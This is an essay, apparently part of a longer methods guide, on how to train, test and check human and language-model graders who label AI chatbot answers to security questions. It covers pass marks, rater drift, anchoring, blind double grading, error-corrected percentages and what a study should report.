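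Setting the pass mark beforehand stops a team from lowering it for a colleague whose help it needs. But a test of ten answers is too short to separate good graders from poor ones. The table shows the chance of passing under the 70 percent rule, ignoring the automatic failure for two-level errors.

| Share of labels the newcomer gets right in the long run | Passes at least one of two 10-answer sets | Passes a single 60-answer test |
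|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 7% |
| 80% | 99% | 98% |

Palermo found that qualifying results predicted later accuracy, but only slightly. People who failed the qualifying test never scored real answers, so we don't know how much less accurate they would have been. Raters who made a two-level error during qualification but later passed were about 0.02 points per answer less accurate than their peers. Experience, advanced degrees and current work as a teacher made no detectable difference. Expertise may matter more for security answers, where graders have to check facts, but excusing experts from the test still seems unwise.

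The choice of test answers also matters, because a newcomer can easily pass or fail a short test depending on which answers happen to be in it. Differences between answers accounted for 22 percent of the variation in accuracy, and differences between raters for 3 percent. All of these raters had qualified, so the small figure for raters doesn't mean that anyone could do the job.

Each criterion needs its own pass mark, well above the score a new grader would get by always choosing the most common label. A mark of 80 percent would be nearly useless for directness in the security study, because calling every answer direct would have been right about 83 percent of the time. A sensible reference point is how often the original graders agree with one another on the same answers. For relevancy, where almost every answer has the same label, the test needs extra answers that probably deserve the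 rare label.

Testing a new grader thoroughly can take more time than the new grader saves. Without a fifth person, the four security graders would have had 207 answers each. If all five had first graded the same 60 new answers and then divided the rest, each original grader would have had about 214. If only two of the original four had graded each test answer, each would have had about 184. That reduction makes the following procedure practical, but it is a proposal, and none of these studies used it in this form.

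1. Give the newcomer the written codebook, without any spoken explanation, and ten trial answers to practise on. Write down every question the newcomer asks, add the answers to the codebook, and apply any new rule to earlier answers too.
2. Discuss the practice labels, then repeat the exercise with ten other trial answers.
3. Set a pass mark for each criterion.
4. Choose 60 answers that nobody has graded. The newcomer grades all of them, and two of the original graders grade each one, in changing pairs. Nobody discusses the answers until all the labels are in.
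5. Have the original graders settle their own disagreements without seeing the newcomer's labels.
6. For each criterion, compare the newcomer with each original grader and with the settled labels, and count how often the newcomer was stricter and how often more lenient.
7. If the newcomer fails, provide more training and allow one more attempt with new answers.

Comparing the newcomer with each existing grader can show whether the newcomer has learned the codebook or only the habits of the colleague who trained them. A newcomer who matches the trainer on 92 percent of the answers and everyone else on 75 percent has probably learned the trainer's habits. With 30 shared answers per pair, only gaps about this large are informative. Comparing the newcomer's grades with the settled labels covers more answers and is better for detecting strictness. When the newcomer disagrees with a settled label,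 the team should reread the answer, since the original graders may have missed something, as Parikh apparently did with the users' feelings.

### Checking for drift

Passing the test shows how someone graded that week. Over the following months, a grader may slowly become stricter or more lenient, which researchers call drift. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severe a group of essay raters was in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. Graders who become more alike may still be drifting, because a whole team can move together. If security graders see the same outdated password tip in dozens of answers, they may all gradually stop marking it down, and their agreement will stay high. The team has to regrade some old answers to notice this.

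Evidence from school tests suggests that drift is usually small. Palermo found no overall change in accuracy over time, although individual raters varied considerably from day to day. However, scores in that data were given, on average, only about 16 days after the rater started, while the security grading took six months. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a comparison of several rounds of testing. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, short English answers were scored slightly more strictly over time, and essay scoring became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

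Palermo also works for Measurement Incorporated, so both results come from a company that scores tests. The small effect on students' scores doesn't apply directly to a codebook study. A student's score combines many answers, while a figure such as "73 percent fully accurate" depends on one boundary between labels. If graders become more tolerant of trivial errors, many answers could move into "fully accurate" at once.

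To check its raters, the scoring programme that Palermo studied gave them some answers that already had expert scores. These made up 5 percent of the work, and raters couldn't tell them from the others. Two people independently scored another 15 percent. When these checks pointed to a problem with a rater, supervisors reread answers that rater had scored.

A small team can use the same method, but not at the same scale. Each rater in Palermo's data scored about 485 hidden answers on average, while 5 percent of a security grader's 166 answers would be only eight. Hiding 30 settled answers in each grader's work, or about five a month, would add 18 percent to the number of answers they grade and could reveal a large change in strictness but not a small one. Grading the answers in random order also helps, because if the team grades all the password questions in the first month and all the Wi-Fi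 questions in the sixth, drift will look like a difference between topics.

Teams can also misread the results when they regrade old answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example with scores of 1 and 2. In the second round, graders give a 1 to half of the answers that originally scored 1 and a 2 to the other half, and they split the answers that originally scored 2 the same way. The conclusion then depends entirely on which answers the team chose to regrade.

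| Answers chosen for regrading | Original average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a score of 1 and 50 with a score of 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 with a score of 1 and 90 with a score of 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 with a score of 1 and 20 with a score of 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The graders behave identically in all three rows. Real graders are less erratic, but the same effect occurs to a smaller degree whenever labels contain some error. A team that mostly rechecks low-rated answers, perhaps because those seem the most doubtful, will tend to look more lenient the second time even if its grading hasn't changed.

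Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing scores separately within each original level, using a second set of scores from the first round as the baseline. Suppose that during the trial, a second grader called 28 percent of the answers fully accurate that the first grader had called partially accurate. If graders raise 28 percent of such answers to fully accurate six months later, their standard has probably not changed, while 50 percent would suggest that they have become more lenient. The baseline comes from the independent trial labels, which is another reason to save them.

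### Language models as added graders

A team with 828 answers left to grade might now prefer to add a language model instead of a fifth colleague. In Parikh's study, where the judgement needed no specialist knowledge, six models from three companies applied the codebook to every conversation, and a code counted as present if at least three of them marked it. The six models had an alpha of 0.66 on the 50 conversations where the three people had an alpha of 0.46.

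The six models did better still on a simpler label, which records whether the model in the conversation kept its position or gave in. On 198 conversations, each of the six agreed with Parikh's labels at a kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. When they used simple rules that Parikh had written before the codebook, kappa was 0.68 to 0.81, so the codebook evidently contributed to the higher agreement.

Higher agreement among models doesn't prove that their labels are better, because the models may all misapply a definition in the same way. For the same reason, a team shouldn't pool models and people in one agreement figure. With three people and six models, only three of the 36 pairs of graders consist of two people.

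Parikh also used the alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025 for deciding whether a model can replace human graders. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how close that person and the model each come to the remaining people's labels. The model gets a small allowance, so it can pass even if it does slightly worse than the people. Parikh measured closeness by dividing the number of codes both graders marked by the number at least one of them marked. If one grader marks "empathized" and "warned" while another marks "warned" and "provided an alternative", they share one code out of three, so their closeness is 0.33.

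With the people's original labels, four of the six models passed, each against all three people. With the labels that Parikh had adjudicated, no single model passed, and the six models' majority label passed against only two of the three people. The models' labels hadn't changed, but adjudication had made the people's labels more alike, so each person left out matched the other two better and was harder to beat.

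The test therefore favors the models when the human graders are badly trained. The students still disagreed often after 45 minutes of instruction, which made the models look like good replacements. The adjudicated labels are not independent of the models either, because at least three models had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks that Parikh accepted. A more convincing test would use people who had trained until they agreed on new conversations and had labeled the test set without influence from the models.

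Other models were poor at predicting which of Parikh's codes people would apply consistently. What they were predicting was unstable, though, since the three people's own patterns of agreement differed a good deal, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.65 between them. A team that wants to know which definitions work still needs people to apply them.

Parikh's experience also suggests two precautions. In an early run, the models avoided codes whose notes mentioned low agreement, so the team should remove such comments from the version of the codebook it gives a model. Because the graders came from companies whose models the study was comparing, Parikh also recalculated the main results three times, leaving out one company's graders each time. All six main differences between companies remained.

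### What a model needs from the codebook

If a codebook works for a human newcomer, a team may be able to give it to a model almost unchanged. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested this with three codebooks that economists had written for human graders. One defines when a chat message contains a promise. The other two sort messages from experimental games by how many steps of strategic thinking they show. The table gives the share of GPT-5.4's labels that matched the human ones.

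| Instructions | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definitions | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| Full definitions and background | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| Full definitions, background and examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 needed full definitions for strategic thinking, a technical concept with specific levels. It could already recognize promises in general, and it seems to have learned from the codebook's 21 examples where these researchers drew the line. Changing the layout of the instructions or telling the model to act as an expert made no reliable difference, and letting it reason for longer didn't help once it had the full definitions. Time spent on definitions and borderline examples in a security codebook is therefore likely to help both people and models.

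The paper's main result, a range of 82 to 88 percent, applies only to GPT-5.4. The other three models ranged from 68 to 87 percent with the same full instructions. The test also included only messages on which two human graders had agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. If the two people agree on 80 percent of messages and the model matches them on 85 percent of those, its average agreement with a person over all messages is at most 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 78 percent, because it can match at most one of the two on each disputed message. The messages were also short, and a grader could judge them from the text alone, whereas a security grader has to compare several hundred words with outside sources.

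A good match with human labels also depends on a sound codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* distinguishes applying a clear definition wrongly from correctly following a definition that leaves out something important. Suppose a political scientist wants to count peaceful protests but forgets to say whether to include riots. Human graders would probably ask about this in the first practice round, but a language model returns a plausible label for every article, with no sign that the definition is incomplete.

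In the paper's simulation, a peaceful protest raises an outcome by 1 and violence lowers it by 5. The codebook doesn't exclude violent events, so even experts who make no mistakes label them as protests. Statistical correction doesn't remove the resulting bias because it relies on those experts' labels. Reducing the model's error rate from 20 percent to zero makes the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong.

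A security codebook could leave a similar gap by not saying whether the word "especially" makes outdated password advice acceptable. A model would then pick one interpretation and might apply it to every answer. It therefore seems best to train a new human grader first and fill the gaps their questions expose before giving the codebook to a model. *What is a protest anyway?* suggests a demanding final check, in which two experts who have only the codebook and cannot talk to each other should agree almost perfectly.

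Çelebi and Penczynski propose an easier check: reword the codebook and see whether the model's labels change. If they do, the instructions are probably too vague. But stable labels don't show that the codebook is complete, because a model may fill the same gap in the same way every time.

A model, like a new human grader, needs a separate pass mark for each criterion. Mei and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model code the papers they couldn't read themselves. They compared its answers with human ones on 125 papers, 25 from each of the five human coders, and published its results only for questions it got right more than 75 percent of the time. Drawing equally from the coders was a good idea because the model couldn't do well by matching one person's habits. But 75 percent is too low for questions that nearly always have the same answer. Only 11 percent of the hand-coded papers reported whether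 an ethics board had reviewed the study, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 89 percent of the time.

Models can also change during a long project, when a company replaces one version with another. Donoghue and Sgammato note that comparing an old scoring program with a new one involves the same statistical problem as comparing human scores from two periods. A team that has to switch models halfway through should therefore test the new version like any new grader, on answers whose grades are already settled. The team should compare the results separately for each original grade before using the new version on other answers.

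## From single-graded answers to reported results

Once the graders have passed their tests and divided the work, most answers get only one grader. In the security study, 828 of the 900 answers had a single grader. Prakash and colleagues guarded against errors in these answers' labels by having graders discuss any label they felt unsure about with a colleague, and by having a second researcher check the first one's labels.

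The paper doesn't make clear how thorough the second check was. According to the method section, a second researcher "spot-checked" each grader's work, which suggests the researcher checked only a sample. According to the limitations section, all individually graded answers went through "dual verification", and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed, so readers can't tell how much difference the check made.

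Graders who ask a colleague only when unsure can miss errors, because people are often confident about their mistakes. A grader who believes that passwords should change every 90 days will mark that advice correct without hesitating. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* examined 240 moles and melanomas from a pathology study. Misclassification was lowest when every case received a second opinion and all the reviewers were skin specialists. This doesn't show how much of the improvement came from giving every case a second opinion, but it supports checking every answer rather than only the doubtful ones.

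### Why a checker is not a second grader

A checker who sees the first label may stay close to it, because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects experts too. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore et al., 2022) tested it on doctors who diagnose skin samples. According to Healio (2022), 149 pathologists made 5,322 diagnoses of samples from 90 patients. They first worked without any earlier diagnosis, then saw the same images more than a year later with another specialist's diagnosis.

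The doctors' second diagnoses moved towards the ones they had been shown, even when their own first diagnosis had been correct. *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that this also happened to doctors who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding the first opinion whenever the aim is an independent second one.

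In routine breast screening in England, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed data on 1,119,191 women. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision. Hiding it lowered the odds of recall by about 8 percent, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. However, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women, so it is hard to predict whether a visible first label will raise or lower a published total.

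The evidence closest to codebook grading comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). In that study, 410 online workers labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, and some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87 percent, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed.

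The workers who saw suggestions weren't any faster, though they spent part of their time on an extra question about the suggestions. They weren't experts, and the themes were subjective. A security researcher with a vendor's documentation open should find it easier to reject a wrong label, although the pathologists were also experts and had the evidence in front of them.

### Grading a random share twice

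Anchoring inflates the agreement between a grader and a checker. Suppose a grader misjudges whether an answer is fully accurate in 10 percent of cases. A checker who sees the labels corrects three in ten of these errors and leaves all the correct labels alone. The two then agree on 97 percent of the answers, but 7 percent of the labels are still wrong. If a second grader with the same error rate works without seeing the labels, and their mistakes are independent, the two graders agree on only 82 percent. The 82 percent figure is lower, but it is a much better guide to how reliable a single label is.

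A team can estimate how often its graders agree without grading every answer twice. In the security study, a random 10 percent of the single-graded answers would have been 83 answers, or about 17 more for each grader. If graders matched on 85 percent of those, the 95 percent interval would extend about 8 percentage points either way. With 166 answers, it would extend about 5. The team has to choose the answers at random, because a set of doubtful ones would make the graders look less reliable than they are.

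*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI systems have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. It includes a sample paragraph with an invented example, in which three experts independently grade the same share of responses, a random 10 percent, to check an automated grader.

Blind double grading measures how reliable the labels are, and a check is meant to improve them. A team can do both if the second grader chooses a label before seeing the original label and note, then settles any disagreement with the first grader. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label speakers' attributes in several languages, used this order with a language model as the second opinion. Human annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement.

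The comparison showed that the labels people had assigned in an earlier, large batch were nearly always right, but that people had missed about half of the cases for many attributes. The share missed is probably lower across the whole batch, because the researchers re-examined mainly texts on which people and the model disagreed. Still, a second look may help most with completeness, since its faults are omissions.

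A second opinion also adds errors. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, the second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had not. Of these, 82 had cancer and 530 did not. If a security team lowered an answer's grade whenever either grader found a fault, it would catch more real faults but also record more false ones, and the published accuracy would fall. It is safer to lower the grade only when both graders agree on the passage at fault and the source that contradicts it.

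### How grader errors change a percentage

If graders fail as many accurate answers as they pass flawed ones, the errors cancel and the overall percentage is still right. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for cases where the errors don't cancel. They designed it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, but the same reasoning works for grades.

Let *p* be the true share of fully accurate answers and *q* the share that graders mark fully accurate. Let *a* be the share of accurate answers that graders recognise as accurate, and *f* the share of flawed answers that they recognise as flawed. The marked answers include the accurate ones that graders recognise and the flawed ones that they miss:

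q = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + f − 1) / (a + f − 1)

In the security study, *q* is 0.73. If graders recognise 95 percent of accurate answers and 90 percent of flawed ones, the true share of accurate answers is 0.63 / 0.85, or 74 percent. If they recognise 98 percent of accurate answers and 80 percent of flawed ones, it is 0.53 / 0.78, or 68 percent. The table shows how both cases produce the same published figure.

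| Accurate and flawed answers recognised | Truly accurate, out of 900 | Accurate and marked accurate | Flawed but marked accurate | Total marked accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 667 | 634 | 23 | 657 (73%) |
| 98% and 80% | 612 | 599 | 58 | 657 (73%) |

The graders in the two rows are about equally good, with 94 and 92 percent of their labels correct. But those in the first row make errors in both directions, which nearly cancel, while those in the second mostly miss faults. The second pattern seems more likely for accuracy, because it is easier to overlook an outdated menu step than to invent a fault and find a source for it. If so, 73 percent is probably a little too high.

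The formula needs good estimates of *a* and *f*, which are hard to get. A random sample of 83 answers would contain only about 22 flawed ones. If graders recognised 80 percent of those, the true value of *f* could be anywhere from about 60 to 92 percent. With *a* fixed at 98 percent, the corrected share of accurate answers would then lie between 57 and 72 percent. The formula can even give an impossible result. For relevancy, where the published figure is 98 percent, the corrected share would be 101 percent if *a* were 97 percent and *f* were 90 percent.

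A team can avoid part of this problem by sampling from each label separately. Suppose two other graders carefully regrade 50 answers marked fully accurate and 50 marked lower, without seeing the labels. They find an error in four of the first 50 and no error in five of the second 50. The corrected share of fully accurate answers is 0.73 × 0.92 + 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.70. This uses the 100 extra gradings more efficiently, because half go to answers with the rarer label.

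Grader errors also make models look more alike. If *a* and *f* are the same for both models, the published gap is the true gap multiplied by *a* + *f* − 1. When *a* is 98 percent and *f* is 80 percent, a true difference of 10 points appears as about 8.

### Sampling error and the mix of questions

Even perfect labels would leave some uncertainty, because the 900 questions are only a sample of those people might ask. For a share *p* of *n* answers, the 95 percent interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]. For 73 percent of 900 answers, that is about 3 percentage points either way.

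The study's smallest topic, smart devices, has 19 answers. GPT-4 was fully accurate on 17 of them, or 89 percent, the highest share of any topic. One more flawed answer would have moved the topic from first place to third. The simple formula for a confidence interval works badly with so few answers, but the Wilson interval gives a range of 69 to 97 percent. On completeness, 12 of the 19 answers were in the top level, and the Wilson range is 41 to 81 percent.

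Grading more answers would reduce sampling error but not grader error. With 9,000 answers, the interval around 73 percent would shrink to about 1 point either way. If the graders missed a fifth of the flawed answers, the figure would still be about 5 points too high.

The overall percentage also depends on how many questions the team collected on each topic. Authentication, which includes passwords, accounts for 449 of the 900 questions, and only 69 percent of its answers were fully accurate. If each of the seven topics counted equally, GPT-4's accuracy would be 79 percent instead of 73. A team can't call either figure correct without knowing how often people ask about each topic, so it should publish results by topic, with the number of answers in each.

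### Combining criteria and averaging levels

GPT-4 met all four criteria on 415 of the 900 answers, or 46 percent. Readers can't calculate this figure from the results for each criterion (73, 68, 98 and 83 percent), because it depends on how often the same answer failed more than one. The share could be anywhere from 22 percent, if no answer failed more than one criterion, to 68 percent, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. If the criteria were independent, it would be 40 percent, the product of the four percentages.

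The actual figure is higher than 40 percent because faults tended to occur together. Of the 246 answers that were not fully accurate, 139 (57 percent) also fell short on another criterion. The share among fully accurate answers was 37 percent, inferred from the published totals. Faults may have overlapped because some questions were harder, and some of the overlap may also come from the grading, as with indirect openings.

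A combined score gets stricter with every criterion a team adds. Without the directness criterion, 478 answers (53 percent) would have had no faults. Each criterion also adds a chance of grader error. If graders recognise a good answer 95 percent of the time on each criterion, and their errors are independent, an answer that is good on all four has only an 81 percent chance of passing. The score also counts a slow opening the same as dangerous advice, so it should appear beside the separate results, not replace them.

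Averaging the three levels hides different information. These are two of the study's results for completeness, with the levels scored 3, 2 and 1.

| Questions | Fully complete | Partially complete | Minimally complete | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart devices (19) | 63% | 26% | 11% | 2.52 |
| Procedural (299) | 57% | 41% | 2% | 2.55 |

The means are almost equal, but answers about smart devices were more often complete and also more often in the bottom level. (With 19 answers, 11 percent is only two.) Averaging also treats the two steps between levels as equal, and the ranking here depends on that assumption. If a fully complete answer is worth 1 and a minimally complete one 0, smart devices score above procedural questions when a partially complete answer is worth less than 0.4, and below them when it is worth more. A team can still publish an average if it also publishes the share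 of answers at each level.

### Grading only where another model failed

Prakash and colleagues were right to publish no scores for Gemini and Llama, which they graded only on questions where GPT-4 had fallen short. Suppose GPT-4 and an equally good rival each answer 415 of 900 questions perfectly, including 280 that both answer perfectly. The rival would then be perfect on 135 of the 485 questions that GPT-4 did not answer perfectly, which is 28%, compared with 46% of all 900.

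| Questions graded | GPT-4 perfect | Rival perfect |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 46% | 46% |
| The 485 where GPT-4 fell short | 0% | 28% |

The team chose the 485 questions by looking at one model's mistakes, so the rival's 28 percent can't be fairly compared with either GPT-4's overall 46 percent or GPT-4's score on those questions. The first comparison makes the rival look worse than GPT-4, and the second makes it look better.

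The choice suited the team's aim of finding out whether the other models shared GPT-4's patterns of error, but the team could not measure how often those models failed where GPT-4 had succeeded. For lack of time, the researchers also stopped reviewing Gemini and Llama answers once they had observed a pattern, so the number of errors they recorded depends partly on when they stopped. If they had graded both models on 172 randomly chosen questions, each model's share of perfect answers would have had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. They could have detected a large difference, but they would have had fewer errors to study.

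The paper's counts are harder to follow than they need to be. The most likely sequence is this:

1. GPT-4 answered 900 questions, and 485 of its answers were imperfect.
2. The researchers linked 304 of the 485 to a recurring pattern of error. The other 181 were imperfect in ways that belonged to no pattern.
3. They began checking the other two models on those 304 questions and stopped after 172.
4. They graded 172 answers from each model, or 344 in all. Together with the 900 from GPT-4, this gives the paper's total of 1,244.

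An appendix attributes 304 answers to Llama and Gemini, which is probably a mix-up with the number in the second step. Readers would not have to guess if the paper had included a short list like this one.

### What to report

Two reporting standards cover most of what readers need. The first is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for describing any human evaluation of generated text, presented in *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024). Researchers fill in one part separately for each criterion, copying the definition and the question exactly as graders saw them. They also state how they selected the answers, whether any graders were on the research team, how they turned individual labels into published scores, and how well graders agreed with one another and with themselves. The form includes a question about what graders can see while judging, where researchers would disclose that a checker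 saw the first label.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the evaluation starts. For a codebook study, this would mean deciding how to combine the criteria and merge the levels before anyone knows which choice makes a model look better.

The form has no separate question on how many people graded each answer, which is the most important fact about a study that divides the answers among its graders. McCaslin and colleagues require this number for full credit, along with the procedure for settling disagreements. They also require a statement of uncertainty and, if a model was tested on only some of the questions, an explanation of how the evaluators chose them. All of this must be in the report itself, so a link to a codebook stored elsewhere would not count. The standard covers only the reporting, so a badly graded study can still meet it by describing its grading fully.

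Neither standard has a specific item for the number of labels a check changed. The table includes that number along with the other details that matter most when one person grades most of the answers.

| What to report | In the security study |
|---|---|
| Graders per answer | Four for 72 answers, one for 828 |
| How many labels a second person checked, and how many changed | Two different descriptions of the check, and no number of changes |
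| Blind double grading after the work was divided | None reported |
| Share of answers at each level, with the number of answers | Reported, also by topic and type of question |
| Uncertainty from sampling and grader error | Not reported |
| Share of answers that met all criteria | 415 of 900 |
| How the team chose any subset | Explained, but with inconsistent counts |

A team can provide most of these details by publishing a file with one row per answer. Each row would contain a code for the grader, the original labels, any blind second labels, and the final labels. Readers could then calculate agreement, merge the levels differently, or see whether one grader was stricter than the rest.
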